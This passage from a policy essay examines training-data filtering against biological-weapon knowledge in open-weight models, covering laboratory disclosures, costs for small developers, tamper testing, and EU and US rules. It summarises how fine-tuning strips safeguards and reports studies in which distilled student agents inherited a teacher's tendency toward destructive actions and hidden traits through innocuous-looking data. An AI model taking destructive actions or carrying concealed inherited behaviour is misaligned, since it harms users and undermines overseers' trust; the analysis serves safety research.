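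Another drawback of sharing is that the shared methods can remove any unwanted information. *Position* (2026) argues on this basis that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Keyword lists can remove particular facts or historical events, and trained classifiers can remove viewpoints. A filtered public corpus can also shape the models of other developers who don't know what is missing from it. This is a good reason to publish a plain description of what a filter targets and how much it deletes. It is a weaker reason to keep filters secret, because governments that want to censor models can build their own.

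### What the large laboratories disclose

Large AI companies have more staff and computing power for this work than a nonprofit, but they have shared much less of their work. Anthropic has explained the most about its methods. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared several ways of finding such text, from a list of suspicious names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

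Their chosen filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the lead on its corrected multiple-choice test, but Chen and colleagues used different questions and models, so the results don't show which filter was better. Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss on harmless tests at their chosen threshold. They did not test how well the filtering survives fine-tuning, and their post does not announce a release of the classifier or the data.

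The post is still useful to other developers. In a test on artificial examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at recognising harmful documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. When the team used Sonnet to double-check the small model's choices in real training data, the filtered model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples. Small developers can learn from this, for free, to test a filter on real documents before paying for a training run.

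OpenAI has disclosed less about the filter for its gpt-oss models. The models' safety documentation, *gpt-oss*, says the company reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, and that these particularly targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. Using the same filters for both models illustrates non-rivalry, but outsiders cannot use them for their own models.

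OpenAI has since published gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight models that classify content against a policy written by the user. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* gives their licence as Apache 2.0, which allows free commercial use. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that ordinary classifiers need many labelled examples, which are slow and costly to collect, and must be retrained when the policy changes. A small developer could use gpt-oss-safeguard to label a sample of documents and then train a cheaper classifier on those labels, much as EleutherAI did with Llama. But Anthropic's trouble with written instructions suggests that experts should check the labels first.

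Google discloses little about the filtering behind Gemma, its family of open-weight models. NVIDIA, which offers Gemma 4 on its own platform, lists filtering for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. "Safety" is too broad a category for a developer to work out how much virology remained in the training data. AIAL's *Gemma 4*, an outside assessment, gave Google's public summary of the training data a C.

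The danger of helping attackers justifies withholding a filter aimed at real weapons, but not all information about it. A company could publish how many documents it removed, its estimated error rates and a comparison with an unfiltered model without revealing the filter. A comparison like the one Anthropic published would help small developers choose a base model.

### A group that pretrains a 7-billion-parameter model

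A university group that trains a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch benefits most from the public tools because it controls the training data. It can use EleutherAI's code, read about Anthropic's failed attempts and compare its results with the published models. Filtering costs a few thousand dollars, and the group will also have to pay to adapt the filter.

EleutherAI trained its classifier on English, and its blocklist is also in English, so the filter can miss papers in other languages. A paper in Portuguese might contain a few matching species names or abbreviations, but if it contains fewer than two listed terms, the software keeps it without running the classifier. To filter other languages, EleutherAI would have to translate the blocklist as well as add foreign-language papers to the classifier's training data.

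Translating papers with a language model is fairly cheap. EleutherAI spent 1.33 × 10²⁰ FLOPs on rewriting papers in other forms. If translating them into one language took as much compute, it would need about 66 GPU-hours at pretraining speed, or $165 at $2.50 an hour. At a tenth of that speed, it would cost $1,650. A biologist who reads the language would then have to check the translation, and that could easily cost more.

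The filter also goes out of date. Its terms come from papers collected for WMDP, which appeared in 2024, so they may miss the names of newer methods and virus strains. The group has to add new literature before each large training run, which requires someone who can tell which new work belongs in the forget domain. A university with a virology department may have such a person when a small company does not.

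Validation is harder than it looks because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose an expert reads n randomly chosen documents that the filter kept and finds nothing hazardous. With 95% confidence, the true share is then below roughly

3 / n.

If a group reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents from a filtered corpus and finds no hazardous ones, it can be about 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the corpus is hazardous. EleutherAI's strong filter kept about 375 million pretraining documents, so up to about 375,000 hazardous ones could remain. At two minutes per document and $60 an hour, reading the 3,000 documents would cost $6,000, about as much as the filtering. The group could search for hazardous documents more efficiently by reading those that scored just below the filter's threshold, but that would not give it an estimate for the whole corpus.

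The best test of the filter is to compare the model with a version trained on unfiltered data, but training both doubles the cost. Most small groups would have to rely on EleutherAI's comparison or run their own on a smaller model.

Finally, the group loses data. It can easily replace deleted web pages, since the web offers more text than a small model can use. Good papers on infectious disease are harder to replace because the filter would probably delete the replacements too. A group that needs such knowledge could use a more precise classifier, or train the model on filtered data and later train a restricted version on the missing papers. Rathi and Radford expect the second option to be fairly efficient because, in their experiments, filtering achieved most of its effect early in training. But Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding data after pretraining may work less well than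 including it from the start. The restricted version might therefore be worse at virology than an ordinary model.

### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

A startup that adapts another company's base model for customer service can filter its own fine-tuning data. If the base model was trained on unfiltered data, this only avoids adding more harmful material, because a filter can't remove what the model has already learned.

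A competitive base model with a well-documented filter would help this company, but there isn't an obvious one to choose. EleutherAI documented its filter thoroughly, but its models are weak. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are stronger, but customers can't see how much biology their filter removed. A startup can test the models for proxy knowledge itself, but it couldn't tell whether a low score came from the filter or from a general weakness in biology.

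The startup could add a hardening method such as circuit breaking. Hossain and colleagues include their own implementations of seven such methods in TamperBench, so the startup wouldn't have to program these from scratch. It would still have to train the model and accept some loss of usefulness, for little protection against a willing attacker.

With TamperBench, the startup can at least measure how weak the protection is. A single script runs a chosen set of attacks on a model and measures harmful answers and remaining ability. In the published comparison, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each of nine kinds of tampering, or 360 trials per model. If a trial took half an hour on one H100, the full search would cost $450 for one model. The suite mainly measures refusals, so a developer who starts from a filtered model should add a test of biology knowledge.

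Even with a filtered base model, the startup could reintroduce the filtered knowledge by accident. Many companies fine-tune on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. If that other model is unfiltered and writes about virology, the startup's model can learn virology from the text. How much it learns depends on the dataset's topic. If 1% of a 1-billion-token customer-service dataset were dual-use biology, it would contain 10 million relevant tokens, about 3% of the amount in EleutherAI's longest attack. A medical assistant's dataset could contain far more. The startup can run the public filter over this text, and the dataset is small enough to check carefully.

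Some traits can pass to a student model through text that doesn't mention them. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that behaviour associated with a benchmark passed from teacher to student even through sequences of numbers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student agents trained on filtered examples still picked up the teacher's tendency towards destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous. The tendency rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and was 20 points higher than in a comparison group in another, though the results varied a lot between training runs.

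These experiments do not show that a model can learn virology from number sequences. Picking up a habit or getting better at a test may take only a small change in the weights, whereas a long list of specific facts has to reach the student somehow. Benchmark behaviour did transfer, though, which is a reason to test the student's knowledge as well as inspect its data. *Selective Transfer* found that a student can inherit more hidden behaviour from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each token than from finished text. A startup that wants to keep its model filtered should therefore train on finished text, even if it needs more of it.

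Some evidence suggests that filtering a student model's training data can keep it from gaining an unwanted ability. *Deep Ignorance* cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained students of up to 500 million parameters on filtered data and also found that the missing ability was hard to restore. They tested no more than 500 steps of fine-tuning, so the result needs repeating at a larger scale.

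A teacher model's safeguards may also filter the student's training data. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* later gave this kind of filtering as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking questions, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples. The accusation is unproven and the results may have other explanations, but the mechanism is plausible. It would also work for biology if the teacher's provider blocked dangerous biology questions, but the startup could not rely on it because many open models have no such classifiers.

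### A laboratory that trains a protein model

Filtering is easiest for an academic laboratory that trains a protein model, because it can use the labels in sequence databases. It also has nothing to translate, since protein sequences use the same alphabet everywhere. Researchers usually label the source organism when they add a new sequence, so the filter stays up to date with little extra work.

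It also has good examples of data filtering to copy in Evo 2 and ESM3-open. Maiwald and colleagues call data filtering the safeguard of choice for biological foundation models. A laboratory that prefers not to train from scratch can build on ESM3-open and benefit from its filter. The customer-service startup lacks a useful filtered base model like this, whose developers explained what they removed and measured the effect.

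The laboratory's main burdens are lost data and validation. Searching for close matches to viral proteins takes computing power, and a group that works on vaccines may lose the sequences it wants to study. To measure the filter's effect, the laboratory also needs an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, which means paying for two training runs. Text-based tests like TamperBench are little help because a protein model doesn't refuse requests or answer questions. The laboratory would have to run its own recovery test, and the result would probably be discouraging, since undoing the filter on models of up to 3 billion parameters cost less than $80.

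Premise 4 therefore holds well for the protein laboratory, which gets most of what it needs for free. It largely holds for the group that pretrains a text model, if the group can pay for experts. It mostly fails for the startup, which needs someone else to provide a good filtered base model. Many small developers work like the startup, so one strong, well-documented filtered model would help them more than better filter code would.

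### A public tool and a weakest-link outcome

Free tools don't guarantee a world without dangerous open models. That outcome would also be a public good, since everyone would benefit from it, but a different kind. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described goods that depend on the smallest contribution. His example was an island where each resident builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in where the dike is lowest, so the protection for the whole island is

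G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

where xᵢ is the height of resident i's dike. Making a high stretch higher achieves nothing. With most public goods, such as a fund for street lamps, the contributions add up instead.

Open models resemble the dikes because an attacker can choose among them. If dⱼ is how much model j could help an attacker after tampering, the danger from all open models is

D = max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ).

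Suppose three open models would score 70, 55 and 40 on a biology test after tampering. If the developer of the middle model filters its data and lowers that model's score to 30, D is still 70. Acting alone, only the developer of the strongest model can reduce D, and it can't reduce D below 55, the middle model's score.

The main argument that filtering is futile for small developers is that strong models such as Kimi K2.6 are already public and nobody can withdraw them. An attacker who finds that a university's model lacks virology knowledge can download a better one within the hour, so the university has spent money and lost useful data without making anyone safer.

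The argument is strong against skilled attackers, who would look for the best model. It is weaker against impulsive or uninformed people, who may use whatever model comes with an app or runs on their laptop. If qⱼ is the probability that such a person uses model j, the expected help is

E = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ.

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three models, E falls from 59.5 to 52 when the middle developer filters. In this case, each filtered model helps a little, in proportion to how many people use it. Disappointed users can easily switch to another model, and the benefit shrinks if they do, so it's probably real but small.

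Another reply is that the strongest open model keeps changing. Today's unfiltered models will remain available, but they won't get much better at biology unless someone does further work on them. If developers filtered the training data for all stronger models from now on, the help available to an attacker would grow more slowly, leaving more time to improve DNA screening and other defences. This depends on nearly every leading developer taking part, and any one of them could undo it with a single unfiltered release. Developers of small models have little influence on this.

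Moonshot is one company with such influence. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it plans to publish by November 4, 2026. The company said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, lower than the 90.5% of a similar version without these measures but higher than its predecessor. If Moonshot's figures are right, filtering slowed the rise in its models' hacking ability but didn't stop it. Nobody has independently verified those figures.

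Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered whether the release would significantly advance the frontier of biological capability, one of the questions listed in the *gpt-oss model card*. This is a sensible question for any single release, but it can become an excuse, because each developer can point to a slightly stronger model that already exists, and the maximum capability then rises in many small steps.

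Hirshleifer's dike example also suggests a practical use for shared tools. If one islander is too poor to build a proper dike, the neighbours gain more by helping that person than by raising their own. Cheap filters could similarly help a developer who is willing to filter but can't afford to build the tools. They won't change the behaviour of a developer who has the money but doesn't want to filter, and most of the strongest open models come from companies with plenty of money. Free tools would keep those companies from citing cost as a reason not to filter, but persuading them takes pressure from governments or customers.

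### Who uses the tools and who maintains them

Data filtering is becoming more common, but mostly among organisations that build their own filters, such as OpenAI, Moonshot and the developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2. Moonshot's announcement concerned cyber data and doesn't show that it filtered out dangerous biology too. Its reasons may include politics as well as safety, since China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before.

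These examples support filtering as a practice more than they support premise 4. There is no well-known case of a small company using EleutherAI's code to filter a competitive text model, which is unsurprising because the code is only about a year old and few small companies pretrain models. Researchers are the most natural users for now, because they can study the published models without paying to train new ones.

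Gifts and public money made the public tools possible. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the GPUs that EleutherAI used to develop its filters, and a fellowship in Cambridge paid part of lead author Kyle O'Brien's costs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed staff. The team ran its tampering experiments on Isambard, a British research computer. A group of universities and the Met Office, the national weather service, help maintain it.

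This kind of support suits a research project, which ends when the paper comes out. Afterwards, someone has to keep adding new terms and languages to the filter, checking errors that users report, and repeating the tamper tests when better attacks appear. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench so that other researchers can add attacks and defences. This allows the work to be shared, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

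Users have little reason to pay for upkeep on their own. Suppose a yearly update of the filter costs $50,000 and saves each of 20 developers $10,000. Together they would save $200,000, four times the cost, but no developer would pay $50,000 to save $10,000, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A fee could cover the cost only if developers who didn't pay were denied access, and then the filter would no longer be a public good. The Counterfactual calls for more funding for safety research on pretraining. For small developers, a modest maintenance budget may be worth more than another new method, and a government institute or a foundation is most likely to fund it.

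A funder with more money could also pay for a competitive base model with a documented filter, which maintenance can't provide. That would cost far more than EleutherAI's $476,000 contract for all its pretraining runs, and the model would need replacing as better ones appeared. It would be cheaper for a company that already trains open models to filter the training data for one of them properly and publish a comparison with an unfiltered version. The company would pay for the filter once, and every small developer who fine-tuned the model would benefit.

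## What biosecurity rules and norms ask of small developers

A shared filter saves a small developer money, but it helps the developer comply with rules only if the people who write and enforce those rules accept it (premise 5). The main AI laws cover only large training runs or companies with large revenues, so most small developers have no legal biosecurity duty that a filter could help them meet. But they can still face expectations under voluntary standards and from hosts and customers.

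### Who the laws cover

Lawmakers can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, so they rely on the amount of computation used to train it as a rough proxy, often together with the developer's revenue.

| Law | Developers it covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with a general-purpose model | Over 10²³ FLOPs, as a guideline |
| EU AI Act | Those with a model that poses systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOPs |
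| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOPs and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOPs and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |

These numbers are easier to grasp as money. At $2.50 per H100-hour and the speed the *Deep Ignorance* team reached in pretraining, C FLOPs cost

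C / (5.58 × 10¹⁴ · 3,600) · $2.50.

That is about $124,000 for 10²³ FLOPs, $12 million for 10²⁵ and $124 million for 10²⁶.

Each full training run in *Deep Ignorance* took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, less than a third of the lowest threshold. A university group that wanted a more competitive 7-billion-parameter model might train it on 15 trillion tokens, which would take

6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

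In the EU, this would count as a general-purpose model, but it would need about 16 times as much computation to reach the threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers the model capable enough, but it is unlikely to do so for one this small.

A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model is even further from these thresholds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company becomes the legal provider of a model it modifies only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guideline for a significant change is a modification that uses a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the startup would have to fine-tune on about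 5 trillion. California's law counts the computation that a developer has used or plans to use itself, so downloading a very large model doesn't make a startup a frontier developer.

A laboratory that trains a protein model probably falls outside these laws. The Commission's guideline for general-purpose models covers those that generate language, images or video, not amino-acid sequences. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ FLOPs, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The largest version of Evo 2, at roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, would have exceeded that threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* recounts. This leaves a gap in the rules, and RAND's Steph Guerra told Axios that open biological tools and data, including those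 from academic research, concern her more than the proprietary ones that drug companies use.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that no current model meets the compute threshold. These claims can't both be right, because a large frontier developer must also be a frontier developer, and if no model met the threshold, the law would cover no one. Epoch AI's public estimates put a few training runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the company count is more believable.

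### What the laws require

Developers of general-purpose models in the EU have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If they release the weights under a free and open-source licence, they are exempt from the first two. The university group with the competitive model would therefore need a copyright policy and a data summary. Neither is a biosecurity duty, although the summary would be a natural place to describe a filter.

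The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their developers have to evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections, as Tse and colleagues summarise. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. It lists biological weapons among the risks developers must assess and filtering training data among the possible safeguards. Under the Code, safeguards should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model.

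The Code adapts some duties to open weights. Developers have to protect weights from theft only until they publish them. *Beyond the Binary* notes that because developers can't easily monitor open models, the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model. European regulators have therefore accepted in principle that an open developer may need something other than a deployment-time filter.

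The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is mainly a transparency law. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk of very serious harm, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form, unless the other source is also an AI model. A developer therefore probably can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too.

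In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, adds that only large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York's law imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

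Neither the EU's law nor California's requires developers to filter prompts. This weakens the complaint that these two laws demand something open developers can't provide.

### The American review leaves out open models

In 2024, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government define which dual-use models need testing before anyone publishes their weights. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, but the review plan that the White House showed AI companies on August 4 excluded open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

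*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on American media, describes a plan for companies to voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities for review. Open-weight models might face review later if they made a leap in capability. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so developers can't check exactly which models it covers. Because selection for review depends on skill in cyberattacks, even a closed model might escape review if it were dangerous only in biology.

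In the accord they signed with Trump on September 29, six large technology companies promised internal controls for biological and other threats, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that it doesn't appear to apply to the rest of the industry, so a small developer has no duties under it.

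Liability law could reach further, since it generally has no compute threshold. Baker Botts also reports that a new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. According to Tse and colleagues, it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm. A documented filter might help a small developer show a court that it had taken reasonable care, but nobody can yet say how much.

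### Expectations without a statute

Researchers have begun to describe what careful open release should involve, and the best-known attempt is the set of four "proportional evaluation" approaches that Paskov and colleagues published through RAND in May 2026. Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed satisfied all four, so the set is a proposal rather than an established norm. A small developer who ignored it would not be unusual, since much larger developers also fall short of it.

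A test can suit open weights and still be too expensive for a small group. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to judge this for the EU's rules. Under this approach, outlined in Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, an evaluation must give the developer meaningful information about the risk, be necessary, and be worth its burden, which includes computing, staff time and delays.

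By this standard, a fine-tuning test seems reasonable for a group that pretrains its own filtered model. The long attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 10 GPU-hours per run on the lower estimate, while pretraining took 15,632. Twenty such runs would add 1.3% to the computation. A full study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory would be much harder to justify for a model that performs poorly on simple biology questions.

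Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They recommend stricter capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They consider worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. The results would place a model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified copies, and the developer publishes the weights.
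- In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or gives access only to approved users.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

The framework is less demanding for models well below the frontier, recommending simplified evaluation and self-governance. Most small developers who train from scratch would fall in this group. The allowance is sensible, although a company that publishes open models helped write the framework.

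RAND's August 2026 defence strategy sets expectations for the whole system rather than for each developer. Of its nine measures, three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models. One expands the screening of biological products and customers. Three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, tracing attacks to their source and rapid outbreak response. The other two detect misuse by monitoring AI use and sharing warning signs. A small open-weight developer can help restrict access by filtering its training data, but it has no customer traffic to monitor. RAND doesn't expect any single safeguard to stop an attack, so a filter that only delays some attackers could still be useful.

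### What hosts, customers and funders ask

A hosting platform such as Hugging Face could enforce conditions that a small developer can't. Tse and colleagues regard such platforms as the natural place to check users and inspect models, and recommend that they take over some of the monitoring that developers can no longer do. In practice, the conditions seem loose, since Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed. Tse and colleagues also note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

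Business customers seem to care about risks other than biosecurity. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes a congressional report on how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. DoorDash described precautions such as verifying the model files and treating the model's outputs as untrusted, but these protect the company's own systems, and a food-delivery company has little reason to test a model for virology knowledge.

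Funders could have more influence over university groups, which depend on grants and often fall below every legal threshold. A foundation could require applicants to filter their training data, test their models' resistance to tampering and publish the results, and it could pay for this work. Public examples of such grant conditions are hard to find. The closest equivalent is the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which would require researchers to accept security rules in return for access to sensitive data.

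Shared tests might become an informal requirement before any of these conditions do. In December 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft and partners including Hugging Face released Model Risk Bench, a free set of risk definitions, tests and training methods for reducing risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Its risk categories are also used in a public safety ranking of open and closed models, which covers both harmful and legitimate requests. A startup might feel pressure to do well in the ranking even if no law requires it. But a test that only measures refusals would give little credit to a filtered model that tries to answer a virology question and gets it wrong, so the sponsors would also have to measure knowledge.

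### Which duties a filter can meet

Biosecurity rules and norms place three kinds of duties on small developers. Outcome duties require them to show that the risk is acceptable. Process duties require them to document, test and report. Control duties require them to monitor users, block answers or withdraw a model.

| Duty | Examples | What a training-data filter contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Reducing systemic risk in the EU; qualifying for the green zone | Helps if the model stays incapable after tampering |
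| Process | Transparency reports; data summaries; tamper tests; incident reports | Gives the developer a safeguard to describe and test, but the developer still has to do the paperwork and the tests |
| Control | Monitoring use; blocking prompts; closing accounts; recalling a model | Cannot meet the duty |

Filtering training data is enough on its own only when a rule or norm requires filtering or some reasonable precaution before release. If the developer must instead achieve a particular safety outcome, filtering can help substantially because it directly affects what the model knows. But the developer still needs evidence that the effect is large enough, and a biology filter doesn't address cyberattacks or other risks that the same duty may cover.

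Shared tools save the most work on process duties. A small group can reuse EleutherAI's description of its filter, run a public test suite and report the results in a standard form. Reporting incidents is harder because the developer of an open model may never learn of them. The developer can provide an address for complaints and pass on what it receives. That would probably satisfy a duty to report known incidents but not a duty to look for them.

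Filtering training data doesn't let a developer close an attacker's account or recall a downloaded copy, so an open-weight developer can't comply with a rule that requires either, even if its model is harmless. A regulator who wants to allow open models therefore has to write rules that a filter could satisfy. It could require, for example, that users not get substantial help with biological weapons, rather than that the developer block dangerous prompts. The EU's Code mostly takes this more flexible approach, so premise 5 holds there in principle. A particular filter would pass only with proof that the finished model can't provide such help.

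### How to argue that a model is incapable

Safety researchers call such a proof an inability argument. The developer claims that the model couldn't give dangerous help even if someone removed its refusals and tried to improve its skills. For an open-weight model, the claim has to cover everything an attacker could realistically do with the weights:

max K(a(θ), z) < k − m, for all a with cost(a) ≤ B and all z in Z.

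As before, θ stands for the published weights, a for a way of modifying them and K for the resulting capability. B is the attacker's budget, and z is the outside help the model gets, such as scientific papers or a search tool, drawn from a realistic set Z. k is the dangerous level of capability, and m is a safety margin for errors in the tests. If the argument succeeds, the developer doesn't need to show that its safeguards will hold, because the model is not dangerous even without them.

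OpenAI made this kind of argument for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* describes how the company trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web, which partly covered outside help. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model remained below the "High" level for biology even though it was trained with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack".

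METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed whether OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments could show that the model stayed below "High" under certain threat models. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The model received more outside scrutiny than most open models get, but the review should not count as an independent finding that the release was safe.

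To justify relying on a filter, a small developer would need to set a danger threshold that corresponds to real help with a weapon, which a WMDP-Bio score does not. It would have to fine-tune the model on good data, try several methods, and report the most successful run instead of the average. It would also have to test the modified model with relevant papers and tools. Someone without a stake in the release should check the methods.

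The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would fail part of this test, because cheap fine-tuning restored some of their proxy knowledge and they could use answers supplied in the prompt. The filter alone therefore can't support an inability argument. But even the unfiltered model might be too weak overall to give serious help. For a small model, this general weakness would be the main support for the argument, and the filter would add to the safety margin m.

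Reporting that a filter exists is also not enough. Casper and colleagues interpret OpenAI's results as showing that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, in contrast to its successes elsewhere. They suspect that success depends on details of how developers build the filter, which model cards often leave out. A regulator who accepted "we filtered the data" as proof would be unable to tell effective filters from ineffective ones.

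Few small developers could repeat OpenAI's tests, but some could use the results. If a laboratory shows that a strong open model remains below the dangerous level after thorough tampering, a university could argue that its own model must also be below that level because it does worse on every biology test before and after the same fine-tuning. The EU's Code allows developers to rely on a similar comparison with a model that someone has already assessed. This argument would work less well for a specialised biology model, which might be poor at general tasks but very good at the dangerous one.

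The EU Act allows the largest developers, those whose models are trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, to argue to the Commission that a model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A good biology filter might help, but the developer would also have to rule out the other systemic risks.

### Whether the rules protect large companies

Critics of AI regulation worry that large companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger now is the damage restrictions could do to innovation and liberty.

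Fixed costs make this plausible. If an audit costs $500,000, a company with $500 million in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a startup with $2 million pays 25%. A demand for account monitoring is worse for open developers, because they can't meet it however much they spend. Anthropic's chief executive disputes that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and the company sells access to closed models.

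Current laws mostly avoid this problem because their thresholds exempt small companies. In the American review, large closed developers are the ones that face extra scrutiny. There are also business interests on the other side. NVIDIA, a chipmaker and one of the world's largest companies, helped lead the campaign that apparently contributed to the exemption for open models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

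Small developers are more exposed to indirect effects. Most of them depend on base models from larger companies, so a rule that leads those companies to keep their weights private could hurt small developers even if it doesn't mention them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade that would address this. Large laboratories would get legal protection to cooperate on security, and in return would regularly publish capable open models that had passed independent risk evaluations. If those evaluations covered biology and tampering, small developers would get the well-documented base models they lack.

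Shared filters answer part of the complaint about incumbents by lowering the fixed cost of meeting outcome and process duties. Large companies can then no longer argue that only they can afford to be careful. But a small developer benefits legally only if the regulator says which filters and tests it will accept. Otherwise, every small group has to hire a lawyer to find out whether its free filter is good enough. Official approval could also lead developers to keep using a filter after attackers have learned to undo it easily. A regulator could limit this risk by approving filters for a fixed period and requiring new tests before renewal.

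### Whether highly capable models should wait

Some researchers think that no filter yet justifies publishing the most capable models. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers release weights only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks effectively. In Transformer, the same researchers add that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. The argument for waiting is that a developer can still publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one.

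The argument for delaying release is persuasive for a model near the dangerous level, since cheap fine-tuning undoes most current safeguards. It is less persuasive for small models far below that level, where delay inconveniences users and prevents little harm. Delay would also affect startups that build on large open models, because they would have to wait for the base model.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to review open models and ban those that fail. He concedes that determined people could still find copies, but argues that a ban could cover platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies, making the models much harder for ordinary users to get. He may be right about casual users, who are also the people filters stop best. A ban would do much less to stop a funded group that had already saved the weights or could get them abroad.

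MacCarthy also points out that people can remove safeguards from closed models, but the companies that run those models can still repair them.

The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* proposes American restrictions, most of which would apply only if the government found that open models pose an unacceptable biological risk. Its author hopes that safeguards for open models will become robust enough that the restrictions are unnecessary. This gives small developers a reason to improve shared filters even while no law requires such filters.

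### Whether the current risk justifies the burden

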